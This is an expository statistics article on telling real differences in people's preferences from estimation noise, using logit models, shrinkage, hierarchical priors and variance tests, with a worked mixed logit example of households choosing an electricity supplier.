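# Telling real differences in preferences from estimation noise with hierarchical models

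## Why inferred preferences differ between people, and how the variance is divided

Researchers in several fields infer what people want from what they choose. Transport economists estimate how much a commuter would pay to save ten minutes, psychologists estimate how strongly a person dislikes risk, and machine-learning researchers estimate the reward function that explains a person's recorded actions. These estimates almost always differ from one person to the next. Some of the difference is real, because people want different things. The rest is estimation noise, which arises because a finite set of choices never determines anyone's preferences exactly. For example, two people with identical preferences will seldom give the same answers to twenty questions.

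Between-person variance is how much true preference parameters differ across people in the population. Estimation noise is the error in one person's estimated parameters that comes from observing only a finite number of their choices. Researchers usually separate the two with a hierarchical model, in which each person's parameters come from a population distribution that is estimated from everyone's data together. This separation depends on assumptions about how people make choices. When those assumptions are wrong, the estimates can show differences that do not exist or miss real ones.

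### From choices to weights

A person who faces the same pair of options twice may choose differently the second time. The random utility model accommodates this by giving each option i a utility with two parts:

u(i) = v(i) + ε(i)

Here v(i) depends on features of the option that the researcher has recorded, ε(i) stands for everything else, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Researchers have long disagreed about what ε means, though the formulas are the same under either interpretation. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the psychological tradition of Thurstone and Luce treats choice as intrinsically probabilistic. The economist Daniel McFadden treated choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the researcher does not know.

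To get from this picture to a probability one needs a distribution for ε. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, starts from the standard assumptions: the ε terms are independent across options and people, and they all follow the same extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The probability of choosing option i is then

P(i) = exp(v(i)) / [exp(v(1)) + exp(v(2)) + … + exp(v(J))]

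where J is the number of options. Economists call this the logit rule and machine-learning researchers call it softmax. The recorded part of utility is usually a weighted sum of attributes, v(i) = β₁x₁(i) + β₂x₂(i) + …, and the weights β are the preferences that the researcher wants to know.

If two drinks differ only in sweetness, and one is one unit sweeter, the rule reduces to P(sweeter) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), where β is the person's weight on sweetness. Someone with a weight of 0 chooses the sweeter drink half the time. This rises to 73% for a weight of 1 and 90% for a weight of 2.2, and falls to 10% for a weight of −2.2. Bierlaire notes, however, that choices identify only the product of this weight and the person's scale, which is how strongly their choices follow the modelled attributes relative to everything left out.

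The inferred weight is the value of β that makes the recorded choices most probable. A woman who takes the sweeter drink in 12 of 16 trials has an inferred weight of ln(12/4) = 1.10. On another day, with exactly the same tastes, she might have taken it 10 times or 14 times, and the inferred weight would have been 0.51 or 1.95. The standard error measures this variation: it is the standard deviation that the inferred weight would have if the same unchanged person went through the same trials over and over. For n trials with a sweetness gap of x and a choice probability of p, it is approximately

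standard error = 1 / (x · √(n · p · (1 − p)))

The standard error for the woman who chose the sweeter drink 12 times out of 16 is 0.58. If the drinks had differed by only half a unit, the standard error for a person with about her tastes would have been close to 1, because choices between near-identical drinks provide little information. If she had chosen the sweeter drink all 16 times, her inferred weight would have been infinite, so estimating each person's weight separately can give very poor results when there are few choices per person.

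The same rule turns up when actions have consequences for later actions. A driver who turns left has chosen a street and also a new set of turns. The standard description of such problems is a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a), a discount factor γ for future rewards, and probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ next. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that two literatures with separate origins reach one formula for behaviour in this setting. Both use the long-run value of an action,

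Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

in which the sum runs over the possible next states and V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and carrying on from there. The probability of an action is then

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

with the sum in the denominator running over all available actions a′. Economists derive this by adding an extreme value shock to the reward of every action. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of the reward an agent pursues from its observed sequence of actions, often derive it from a bonus for keeping behaviour varied. For a small σ the agent nearly always takes the best action, and for a very large σ it acts almost at random. The only change from the drinks is that the weights now sit inside r, and the choice probabilities depend on r through all its later consequences.

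### The variance of the estimates

Write β for a person's true weight, b for the inferred one and e for the error, so that b = β + e. Suppose that the errors average zero and have nothing to do with the true weights. To get the variance of b across people, take each person's deviation from the mean and square it. The square contains the squared deviation of β, the squared error, and a cross-term that multiplies the two. Across many people the cross-term averages to zero. What remains is

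variance of b = B + N

where B is the between-person variance and N the noise variance, which is the square of the standard error.

Suppose the true weights on sweetness in a population have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and everyone's inferred weight has a noise variance of 1, about what the sixteen near-identical pairs would give. The inferred weights then have a variance of 2, so a researcher who treated them as the true weights would report twice the actual variance in taste. *Estimating Heterogeneous Effects* (Bonhomme and Denis, 2024) derives this upward bias for studies of neighbourhoods, firms and workers, where economists now routinely estimate one parameter per unit.

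Rearranging the equation lets a researcher estimate B by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, apply this correction to 86 elementary schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, where the parameter is each school's effect on test scores in a given grade. The estimated effects have a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052. After the correction, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects is 0.109. Noise therefore accounts for a little under a fifth of the variance in the estimated effects.

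When noise dominates, the subtraction can give a negative estimate of B, as Hull and Kolesár point out, though statisticians have developed versions that prevent this. A more serious weakness is that a standard error depends on a model of how the data arose. If the model understates the noise, the subtraction leaves some of it in B, where it looks like diversity.

### Reliability

The between-person share of the variance has a name of its own. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, use the intraclass correlation (ICC) in its basic form:

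ICC = B / (B + N)

For the sweetness weights, this correlation is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. It equals the correlation expected between two separate measurements of the same people. If everyone repeated the sixteen trials with unchanged tastes and independent noise, the two sets of inferred weights would have only the true weights in common. Their covariance would be B, each set would have variance B + N, and the correlation would be B/(B + N).

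Reliability in this sense is a property of a measurement in a particular population. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, distinguishes it from the amount of noise. With a noise variance of 30, reliability is 0.14 if the variance between people is 5 and 0.87 if it is 200, although the instrument is equally precise in both cases. University students are more alike than people their age in general, so the same task can have a lower reliability when students take it. A low ICC may therefore result from a noisy task or from similar participants.

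Noise also weakens the correlation between an inferred preference and other measures. The observed correlation between two measures is the true correlation multiplied by √(ICC of the first × ICC of the second). If the true weight on sweetness correlates 0.5 with sugar consumption, the inferred weights have an ICC of 0.5, and sugar consumption is measured without error, the observed correlation will be about 0.35. Karvelis and Diaconescu extend this relation to differences between groups.

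### Shrinkage

Knowledge of B and N also improves the estimate for each individual. An inferred weight far above the population mean is more likely to contain an upward error than a downward one, so it makes sense to pull it back. Let m be the population mean and let the improved guess be

guess = m + λ · (b − m)

With λ = 1 the guess is the raw estimate, and with λ = 0 everyone gets the population mean. The difference between the guess and the truth is (λ − 1)(β − m) + λe, and its average square is

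(1 − λ)² · B + λ² · N

The first term is the price of ignoring real differences, which grows as λ falls, and the second is the noise that gets through. The sum is smallest where its slope with respect to λ is zero, that is, where λN = (1 − λ)B, which gives

λ = B / (B + N)

The best multiplier is thus the ICC. It pulls the guess towards the population mean, which is called shrinkage, and the pull is stronger when the person's data are less informative. If the true weights and the errors are both normally distributed, the guess is exactly the individual posterior mean, which is the average of the plausible values for one person given that person's choices and the population distribution. Hull and Kolesár note that without normality, it is still the best guess any straight-line formula in b can give.

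For sweetness, λ is one half. A person with an inferred weight of 3 gets a posterior mean of 2, and a person with an inferred weight of −1 gets 0. The average squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. But Hull and Kolesár show that shrinkage makes estimates less accurate on average for people whose true weight lies more than √(2 + N/B) standard deviations from the mean. Here the threshold is 1.73, so the raw estimates would be more accurate for about 8% of a normal population, the people with the most unusual tastes.

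Shrinkage makes the posterior means vary less than the true weights. Halving every deviation from the mean divides the variance by four, so the posterior means have a variance of 2/4 = 0.5, which is half the true value. The other half is uncertainty about individuals. Given one person's choices, the plausible values for her weight still have a variance of 1/(1/B + 1/N) = 0.5, which the posterior mean leaves out because it is a single number. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) gives the general result, the Ghosh–Louis theorem, that the posterior means in a two-stage hierarchical model are less dispersed than the parameters they estimate. In the Charlotte-Mecklenburg schools, the standard deviation is 0.121 for the raw estimates, 0.109 for the true effects and 0.097 for the posterior means.

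A fitted hierarchical model gives two measures of how much people differ, but only the variance parameter of the population distribution targets the correct value, 1. The variance of the individual posterior means targets 0.5, so a histogram of those means understates diversity, while a histogram of raw estimates overstates it.

Individual estimates can also be adjusted to have the correct spread. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (2023) infers four parameters for each store and product from inventory decisions and corrects them for "spurious heterogeneity due to estimation error", using the square root of λ as the multiplier. For the sweetness weights, the multiplier is 0.71, which reduces the variance from 2 to 1. The adjusted values are somewhat less accurate than posterior means, with an average squared error of 0.59.

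The effect on a substantive conclusion is easiest to see in the share of people who seem to prefer the less sweet drink (those with a weight below zero). All figures below assume normal distributions.

| Quantity | Variance | Apparent share below zero | Average squared error for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1 | 16% | – |
| Raw inferred weights | 2 | 24% | 1 |
| Individual posterior means | 0.5 | 8% | 0.5 |
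| Estimates rescaled by √λ | 1 | 16% | 0.59 |
| Population distribution in the hierarchical model | 1 | 16% | – |

A beverage company would overestimate the number of customers for the less sweet drink by 50% if it counted raw estimates, and underestimate it by 50% if it counted posterior means.

When the noise variance is the same for everyone, shrinkage moves every estimate towards the same mean by the same proportion. The person with the highest inferred weight therefore keeps the highest posterior mean. Correlations with other variables do not change either, because multiplying a variable by a positive constant does not affect its correlations. The correlation with sugar consumption remains 0.35 and does not return to 0.5.

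Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, analyze the results of coronary bypass surgery at ten New York hospitals. They picked hospitals whose patient counts were within 15% of 550, so that the precision was nearly equal. In units where the noise variance is 1, the ten squared deviations from the state average add up to 11.62, little more than the 10 that noise alone would produce on average. The James–Stein formula, an early form of shrinkage that estimates the multiplier for the deviations from this sum, gives 1 − 8/11.62 = 0.312. The top hospital's deviation drops from 2.05 to 0.64, and the bottom one's rises from −2.15 to −0.67. The ranking of the ten doesn't change. Shrinkage can reorder people only when the estimates for some are more precise than for others.

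### Why one choice per person is not enough

So far we have treated the noise variance as known. In practice, we estimate it by observing the same person choose more than once. Without repeated choices, a model needs further assumptions to divide the variance between real differences and noise.

If each person makes only one choice, a sharply divided population can look the same as an indifferent one. In the divided population, half the people choose option A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, which correspond to tastes of 2.2 and −2.2 in the weights used above. In the indifferent population, everyone chooses A with probability 0.5. Both populations produce a 50/50 split on average and predict exactly the same data, so sampling more people cannot distinguish them.

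Asking everyone the same question twice distinguishes the two populations. A person gives the same answer both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in the divided population and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in the indifferent one. The variance decomposition also applies here, with the choice probability in place of the weight. In the divided population, 41% of people choose A both times. Subtracting the square of the overall share of A gives 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, which is the between-person variance of the choice probabilities (everyone is 0.4 away from the mean of 0.5). The noise variance of a single answer is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two add up to 0.25, the total variance of a 50/50 answer, so the ICC of one answer is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64.

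Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) make the converse point with coins in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. If many coins are each flipped twice, and the four possible sequences of heads and tails come up about equally often, then nearly all the coins must be fair. A coin that landed heads twice has a raw estimate of 1 for its probability of heads, but the results from the other coins are good evidence that its true probability is close to one half.

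Two choices per person reveal the variance of the distribution but not its shape. Tian and colleagues prove that t yes-or-no observations per person give information about only the first t moments of the distribution (the averages of p, p², p³ and so on), so a single choice gives only the mean. A third population, in which 32% of people always choose A, 32% never do and 36% are indifferent, has the same mean and variance as the divided population. In both, 41% of people choose A twice in two choices, and 36.5% choose it three times in three. The two populations differ only when a fourth choice is added. Then 32.8% of the divided population choose A every time, against 34.3% of the third, and a gap that small takes a large sample to detect. Short records are therefore poor evidence of whether the public consists of two moderate camps or of two absolute camps with an indifferent group between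 them.

Adding more people does not make up for this if the researcher pools the raw estimates. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, trace the problem to F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s wanted to find the distribution of ability in a population from tests with few questions. They measure error as the average distance one would have to shift the estimated distribution to turn it into the true one. For a histogram of raw estimates, this error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of choices per person, however large the population. If the researcher instead estimates the distribution directly, choosing the one that makes everybody's answers most probable, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, provided there are enough people. This improvement is the basic argument for a hierarchical model. Tian and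 colleagues show, however, that for some populations no method can get the expected error below 1/(4t), which for two choices per person is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Repetition helps only if a person's choices are independent of one another given that person's weights. Suppose that everyone is indifferent, but that on the second occasion each person repeats the earlier answer out of habit with probability 0.64 and otherwise picks at random. The share who give the same answer twice is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82, the same as in the divided population. Persistence in a person's answers will count as a preference unless the model includes another term for it. Bonhomme and Denis make the more general point that true effects and errors are both unobserved, so a researcher who allows any pattern of dependence among the errors cannot recover how much the effects vary.

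### Continuous, discrete and sequential versions

Researchers can learn little about the shape of the population distribution from choices alone, so they have to assume much of it. The main kinds of hierarchical model differ in what they assume.

Random-coefficient logit, also called mixed logit, is a logit choice model whose attribute weights vary across people according to an estimated continuous distribution, usually a normal one. To get the probability of one person's whole series of choices, the researcher multiplies the logit probabilities of the individual choices for a given set of weights, then averages the product over the distribution. The variance of that distribution is B, which is estimated together with the model's other parameters.

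A latent-class model replaces the continuous curve with a few unobserved types, each with its own weights, and every person belongs to one type. The model estimates each type's weights and share of the population, so the average over a curve becomes a sum over types. It also gives the probability that a person belongs to each type, based on that person's choices.

In hierarchical Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the parameters of the reward r vary between people, and the choice rule uses the long-run values Q. The method is Bayesian because the researcher starts with a range of plausible population distributions and narrows it using everyone's observed action sequences. This takes more computation than modelling single choices because, as Rawat and Rust explain, the researcher must solve the decision problem again for each candidate reward to find the behaviour it implies.

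## Simulated people with identical preferences

Each kind of hierarchical model described above estimates how much people's preferences differ. One way to check that estimate is to fit the model to data from simulated people with identical preferences, so that the correct answer is zero. The people have to be simulated because nobody can find a real population whose preferences are identical.

Suppose that everyone chooses option A over option B with probability 0.7, and that each person makes ten such choices. Everyone's true weight, the log-odds of choosing A, is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The standard error of each inferred weight is 1/√(10 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.69. Estimating each person's weight separately gives this distribution:

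| Choices of A out of ten | Share of people | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 4.7% | −0.41 or lower |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0 |
| 6 | 20.0% | 0.41 |
| 7 | 26.7% | 0.85 |
| 8 | 23.3% | 1.39 |
| 9 | 12.1% | 2.20 |
| 10 | 2.8% | infinite |

A researcher who treated these weights as exact would conclude that about 5% of people prefer B and 10% are indifferent. Researchers often avoid the infinite weights by adding half a choice to both counts, so that ten out of ten gives a weight of ln(10.5/0.5) = 3.04. Estimation noise alone then gives the inferred weights a variance of 0.50, close to the 0.48 that the standard error implies.

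A split-half correlation reveals the problem. The researcher counts each person's choices of A separately for the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions, then correlates the two counts across people. The expected correlation is zero, because someone who happened to choose A often in one half is no more likely than anyone else to do so in the other. With 200 people, the observed correlation will usually fall between −0.14 and 0.14. If the true weights had a variance of 0.48, the expected correlation would be about a third.

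A hierarchical model also gets this case nearly right. When n choices all have the same probability p, the number of A choices has a variance of n·p·(1 − p), which is 2.1 here. A between-person variance of B in the weights would add roughly

n · (n − 1) · [p(1 − p)]² · B = 4.0 · B

so the model attributes to people only the excess over 2.1. With 200 people, sampling error in the estimate of B has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The model therefore removes nearly all of the false variance of 0.48.

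### A recovery test with prospect theory

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, ran this kind of test on prospect theory, a richer model of choices between lotteries with separate parameters for such things as loss aversion and sensitivity to probabilities. In Study 1, all the simulated people had the same parameter values. The researchers estimated those values both by fitting each person separately with maximum likelihood and by fitting everyone together in a hierarchical Bayesian model. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, quote the finding that the hierarchical method recovered the parameters "somewhat more accurately". Its estimates also varied less.

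This result was almost inevitable because when people have identical preferences, shrinkage removes only noise, so more of it is always better. Giving everyone the group average would do better still, but it could never detect a difference between two people. Scheibehenne and Pachur worry that in real data, the extreme values that a hierarchical model shrinks most may be genuine and stable characteristics of a person.

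Suppose we change the worked example so that 2% of the population prefers B exactly as strongly as the rest prefer A. The between-person variance is now 0.056, and the shrinkage multiplier λ is 0.056/(0.056 + 0.48), or about 0.11. Even if the model uses the exact variance, the average person in the minority gets a posterior mean of about 0.64, which corresponds to choosing A with probability 0.65, when the true probability is 0.3. The hierarchical estimates reduce the average squared error from 0.48 to 0.05, but they make the only unusual people in the population look typical.

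### Why errors in a variance run upward

In about half of all samples from the identical population, the variance of the choice counts falls below 2.1 by chance. The best-fitting value of B would then be negative, but a variance cannot be negative, so the model's estimate is zero. In the other half, the estimate is positive. With no negative estimates to offset the positive ones, the average is above zero. With 200 people it is about 0.02, and one sample in twenty gives an estimate of 0.08 or more.

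Researchers usually report the standard deviation, which is larger than these small variances. The square root of 0.083, for example, is 0.29. Taken literally, a standard deviation of 0.29 around a mean of 0.85 implies that the middle 95% of people choose A with probabilities from 0.57 to 0.80. The bias falls only with the square root of the number of people, so a sample of 50 has twice the bias.

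Most choice models have several weights. If five weights are the same for everyone and the errors are independent, all five variance estimates will be zero in only about one sample in 32. A population with identical preferences would therefore normally produce a few positive standard deviations in a results table.

Bayesian estimation makes it harder to notice that a model can estimate some variance even when everyone has identical preferences. The posterior distribution of a variance covers only positive values, so its mean and the lower end of the usual 95% interval are always above zero. An interval that excludes zero is therefore no evidence that preferences differ, although it is good evidence that an average weight is not zero, because an average weight can have either sign.

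### Priors that rule out small variances

A Bayesian model also needs a prior, a distribution that describes which variances are plausible before the data come in. When several weights vary, the prior covers the whole covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each weight and the covariance of each pair. Most software uses the inverse-Wishart distribution by default because it keeps the computation simple. Akinc and Vandebroek (2017), in *Bayesian Estimation of Mixed Logit Models*, explain why this convenience is costly. In a model with p weights, the prior for any one variance has the form

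B = T / (sum of ν − p + 1 squared standard normal draws)

where the researcher picks T and ν. For B to be close to zero, the sum of squares would have to be enormous. One setting in common use takes ν = p + 3 and T = ν. With six weights, a variance below 0.25 then requires the sum of four squared draws to exceed 36, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

Akinc and Vandebroek measured the consequences with simulated choices from 200 respondents. Each respondent answered 18 questions with three alternatives, described by three attributes with three levels each, which gives six weights. The true variances were 0.25, 1 or 4 across scenarios. They simulated each scenario ten times and fitted the model with 15 different priors, six of them inverse-Wishart. Four of the six did poorly when the true variances were small, because they put almost no probability on values near zero, but did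 well when the true variances were large. An inverse-Wishart prior tuned to small variances showed the opposite pattern. Priors that allow both small and large values, such as Huang and Wand's half-t distribution, did well in most scenarios.

The choice of prior had almost no visible effect on the accuracy of the individual weights, so a researcher who checked only those would not notice that the population variance was wrong. Inverse-Wishart priors also tie large variances to correlations near −1 or 1, which can suggest that people who care more about one attribute also care more, or less, about another. The Bayesian estimates were still almost always more precise than maximum likelihood estimates, even with a poorly chosen prior, so these problems do not justify going back to maximum likelihood.

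The smallest true variance in these simulations was 0.25, so they show that the prior exaggerates small differences. The worked example extends this result to a true variance of zero. With a single weight, the same rule gives ν = 4 and T = 4. Combining this prior with a typical sample of 200 identical people moves the estimate of B to about 0.2, more than twice the value that sampling error alone would exceed in one sample out of twenty. The model then implies that the middle 95% of people choose A with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.85. More data correct this slowly, and with 2,000 people the estimate is still about 0.08. Later work has begun to change its default priors, and *Pólygamma Data Augmentation to address Non-conjugacy in the Bayesian Estimation* (2019) adopts the half-t prior for mixed logit, citing Akinc and Vandebroek's results.

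### Wrong utility functions and unequal questions

Better priors do not help when the model is wrong about how everyone chooses. Suppose that all people value a sweetness gap of x units at √x, so that each further unit matters less, while the researcher's model assumes β·x. Half the sample compares drinks that are one unit apart, and the other half compares drinks that are four units apart, so the true utility differences are 1 and 2. The inferred weights are 1/1 = 1 for the first half and 2/4 = 0.5 for the second. These weights have a standard deviation of 0.25, even though everyone's tastes are identical.

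More choices per person only make the estimate of this false difference more precise. A split-half correlation does not reveal it either, because both halves of a person's record contain the same kind of question and therefore the same error. A latent-class model could classify the two halves of the sample as two types of consumer.

A wrong utility function can make identical people appear to have different preferences, even when the researcher assigns the questions at random. Suppose each person answers one question, with a gap of either one unit or four, and 73% choose the sweeter drink at one unit and 88% at four. No single weight in the linear model matches both figures, since a weight of 1 fits the first but predicts 98% for the second. A distribution of weights with a mean of about 1.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.85 matches both, because averaging over different weights makes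 the predicted share rise more slowly as the gap grows. That distribution would imply that about 9% of people prefer the less sweet drink. Asking each person several questions limits this error, because real differences in taste would make one person's answers more alike than answers from different people, and here they are not.

The same problem can arise with lotteries. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods* (Balcombe and Fraser, 2025) describes a restriction in the power function that most prospect-theory studies use for the value of money. If two lotteries over gains have the same expected value, multiplying all payoffs by the same number never changes which one has the higher value. Under this function, someone who avoids risk over large sums must therefore avoid it over small ones. If people in fact like to gamble with small change, respondents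 who see low stakes will seem to have a different attitude to risk from identical respondents who see high stakes. Balcombe and Fraser add a term that lets behaviour differ near zero, and their model performs better with it. In the simplest version of their model, the estimated curvature for losses is above one, contrary to the usual view that people seek risk when facing losses. In the more flexible versions, it is at or below one.

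Balcombe and Fraser warn, however, that adding flexibility can leave a model weakly identified, which means that many combinations of parameters explain the choices about equally well. Nilsson and colleagues found an important case of this in prospect theory, which values a gain of x at x^α and a loss of x at −λ·x^β. Psychologists use λ to measure loss aversion, but if α is 0.8 and β is 0.9, a loss of 100 weighs 1.58 times as much as a gain of 100 even when λ = 1. Chance variation in the answers can therefore push one person's estimate towards a high λ and another's towards a high β, so that people with the same preferences appear to differ in how they treat losses. Scheibehenne and Pachur avoid the problem by using one exponent for both gains and losses.

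### Testing whether the variance is zero

The standard test fits the model twice, once with B free and once with B fixed at zero, and compares how probable each version makes the data:

LR = 2 · (log-likelihood with B free − log-likelihood with B = 0)

Textbook theory compares this likelihood ratio statistic with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Its 5% critical value is 3.84. But the theory assumes that the true parameter has room on both sides, as *Likelihood ratio test for variance components in nonlinear mixed effects models* (2017) explains, and a variance of zero lies at the edge of what is possible. In about half of the samples from an identical population the best estimate of B is zero, both versions of the model coincide, and LR is zero. Only the other half follow the chi-square distribution. Hence

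P(LR > c) = ½ · P(chi-square with one degree of freedom > c)

For the test to find false differences in 5% of identical populations, the chi-square probability must be 10%, which gives a critical value of 2.71. Using 3.84 instead lowers the false-positive rate to 2.5%, but the test will also miss more real differences. The correction always halves the p-value. In an example from *varTestnlme* (2020), which describes a software package for these tests, the statistic for differences between herds is 14.0, and the correction reduces the p-value from 0.00018 to 0.00009.

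Testing two variances together requires a mixture of three chi-squared distributions, with zero, one and two degrees of freedom, in proportions that depend on the data. In another example from the same package, the proportions are about 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15, which lowers the 5% critical value from the textbook test's 5.99 to about 3.75.

These mixtures are approximations for large samples. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) reviews an exact finite-sample result that Crainiceanu and Ruppert derived in 2004, but that result applies to linear models in which one variance is being tested. For choice models, simulation is the more general solution. The researcher fits the model with B fixed at zero, uses the result to simulate several hundred data sets of the original size, and refits the full hierarchical model to each with the same priors. The refitted variances show what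 estimates to expect when everyone has the same preferences. In the worked example with 200 people, 95% of these variances would fall below 0.083 under maximum likelihood. Under the inverse-Wishart prior they would cluster around 0.2, so an estimate of 0.2 from real data would not be evidence of real differences.

Each simulated person should answer the same questions as the corresponding real person. The simulations in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* do this for an experiment in which every participant answered different questions.

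The simulated choices are generated with the model's own utility function, so the check cannot reveal that this function is wrong. One remedy is to simulate identical people from a more flexible function and refit the simpler model. If everyone answered the same questions, the researcher can instead run a permutation test, shuffling the answers to each question among the respondents and then refitting the model to the shuffled data. Whatever the true utility function is, shuffling preserves the share of people who chose each option but breaks any link between one person's answers. If the variance estimated from the real data is no larger than the variances from shuffled data, the estimate is not evidence of consistent differences between people.

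People's preferences may differ even when the result is not significant. With 200 people making ten choices each, a true standard deviation of 0.29 in the weights would produce a significant result only about half the time.

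## Households choosing an electricity supplier: the random-coefficient logit

The true between-person variance is unknown for real people, so researchers have to judge their estimates of it by indirect evidence. Revelt and Train (2000), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, did this for households choosing an electricity supplier, using a Research Triangle Institute survey of 361 residential customers. In each question, a respondent picked one of four hypothetical suppliers. Train and Croissant (2026), in *Exercise 3*, put the total at 4,308 choices. Most respondents answered all 12 questions, but a few stopped early.

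Some suppliers charged a fixed price per kilowatt-hour. Others charged time-of-day rates of 11 cents from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and 5 cents at night, or seasonal rates of 10 cents in summer, 8 in winter and 6 in spring and autumn. The offers also varied in contract length. During the contract, the supplier guaranteed the price and the customer would pay a penalty for leaving. The supplier could be the local utility, another well-known company or an unfamiliar one. Revelt and Train left each household's last choice out of the estimation so they could try to predict it.

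### The probability of one household's answers

If the researcher knew a household's weights β, the logit rule would give the probability P(i, t | β) that it picks supplier i in question t. The model assumes that the unrecorded influences ε are independent from one question to the next. The probability of the household's whole sequence of answers y is therefore a product:

P(y | β) = P(y₁, 1 | β) · P(y₂, 2 | β) · … · P(y_T, T | β)

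Since the researcher does not know β, the model averages this product over the population distribution g(β | θ), where θ stands for the means and standard deviations that the researcher wants to estimate:

P(y | θ) = ∫ P(y | β) · g(β | θ) dβ

This integral has no simple formula. A computer approximates it by drawing many sets of weights from g, computing the product for each set and averaging the results.

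Suppose a household answers three questions in which the local utility charges 2 cents more per kWh than an unfamiliar company, and the offers are otherwise the same. It picks the local utility first and the unfamiliar company twice after that. In Revelt and Train's estimates, the weight on price is −0.857 per cent, and the weight on the local utility has a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of about 1.6. Three draws are enough to show the calculation, one at the mean and one a standard deviation to either side:

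| Weight on the local utility | Probability of picking it in one question | Probability of the three answers | Share of the column total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.136 | 55% |
| 2.1 | 0.60 | 0.098 | 40% |
| 3.7 | 0.88 | 0.013 | 5% |

The average of the third column, 0.082, is the simulated probability of this household's answers. The computer calculates this probability for every household, adds up the logarithms, and adjusts θ to maximize the sum. Woerman's *Week 12* lecture slides keep the same standard normal draws z throughout and compute each weight as mean + standard deviation · z, so the sum changes only when θ does. Revelt and Train used Halton draws, which cover the distribution more evenly than random draws.

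The example also shows how the data determine the standard deviation. If it were zero, every household would have a weight of 2.1, and the mixed record above would have a probability of 0.098 instead of 0.082. The spread raises the probability of choosing the local utility all three times from 0.21 to 0.30, and of choosing the unfamiliar company all three times from 0.07 to 0.18. A large estimated standard deviation therefore means that many households kept making the same kind of choice. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, measured how much this similarity among a household's choices contributed to model fit in two other data sets. In every version they estimated, it accounted for more than 90% of the improvement in fit over a model without taste differences.

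### How far the households differ

Revelt and Train gave every household the same weight on price, so dividing any other weight by 0.857 converts it into cents per kWh. The version with normal distributions gave these estimates:

| Attribute | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Mean in cents | Standard deviation in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract length, per year | −0.18 | 0.38 | −0.21 | 0.44 |
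| Local utility rather than unfamiliar company | 2.10 | 1.56 | 2.45 | 1.82 |
| Well-known rather than unfamiliar company | 1.52 | 0.95 | 1.78 | 1.11 |
| Time-of-day rates | −8.29 | 2.57 | −9.66 | 3.00 |
| Seasonal rates | −8.53 | 2.13 | −9.95 | 2.48 |

The average household wants a discount of about a fifth of a cent for each year of contract. But the standard deviation across households is twice the mean, which implies that 31% of them prefer a longer contract. Revelt and Train suggest that these customers value the protection against price increases. Attachment to the local utility is more widespread, and only 9% of households would prefer an unfamiliar company at the same price. This fits the experience in California, where only 1% of residential customers had switched supplier after two years of open competition.

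The estimated standard deviations are roughly 10 to 15 times their standard errors, too large to be explained by the sampling error that can make identical households appear to differ slightly. A wrong model of how households choose could still explain them, and the estimates for time-of-day rates give some reason to worry about this. The average household treats these rates as equivalent to a fixed price of 9.7 cents, close to the 9.5 cents it would pay if it used three quarters of its electricity during the day. No household could actually pay an average of more than 11 cents or less than 5 under these rates, but the estimated distribution implies that 33% of households treat them as equivalent to a fixed price above 11 cents and 6% to one below 5. Revelt and Train call this spread larger than reasonable. Some households may dislike variable prices for reasons unrelated to their average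 bill, and the bell curve may also be the wrong shape for the distribution of preferences.

To see how much the shape of the distributions matters, Revelt and Train fitted three more versions. One used uniform distributions, one used triangular distributions, and one kept the normal for the first three attributes but gave the two variable rates log-normal distributions, which have a long tail on one side and allow only negative weights here. The log-normal version fitted best, with a log-likelihood 28 points above the all-normal version. The share of households that prefer a longer contract hardly depends on the choice, ranging from 29% to 32% across all four versions. However, the standard deviation of the weight on time-of-day rates is 3.9 in the log-normal version and about 2.6 in the other three. Estimates for people with extreme tastes also depend on the shape. The normal version implies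 that 4% of households would want more than a cent off for each year of contract, while the uniform version implies that none would.

### Locating one household in the distribution

The estimated distribution describes the population without indicating where any particular household lies. Bayes' rule supplies that information:

h(β | y, θ) = P(y | β) · g(β | θ) / P(y | θ)

In the three-draw example, the probabilities under this rule are the shares in the last column of the table. The individual posterior mean is 0.55 · 0.5 + 0.40 · 2.1 + 0.05 · 3.7, or about 1.3. The three answers alone would suggest a weight of 1.0, but shrinkage pulls the estimate towards the population mean of 2.1. One can also read h as the distribution of weights among all households that would give these answers to these questions.

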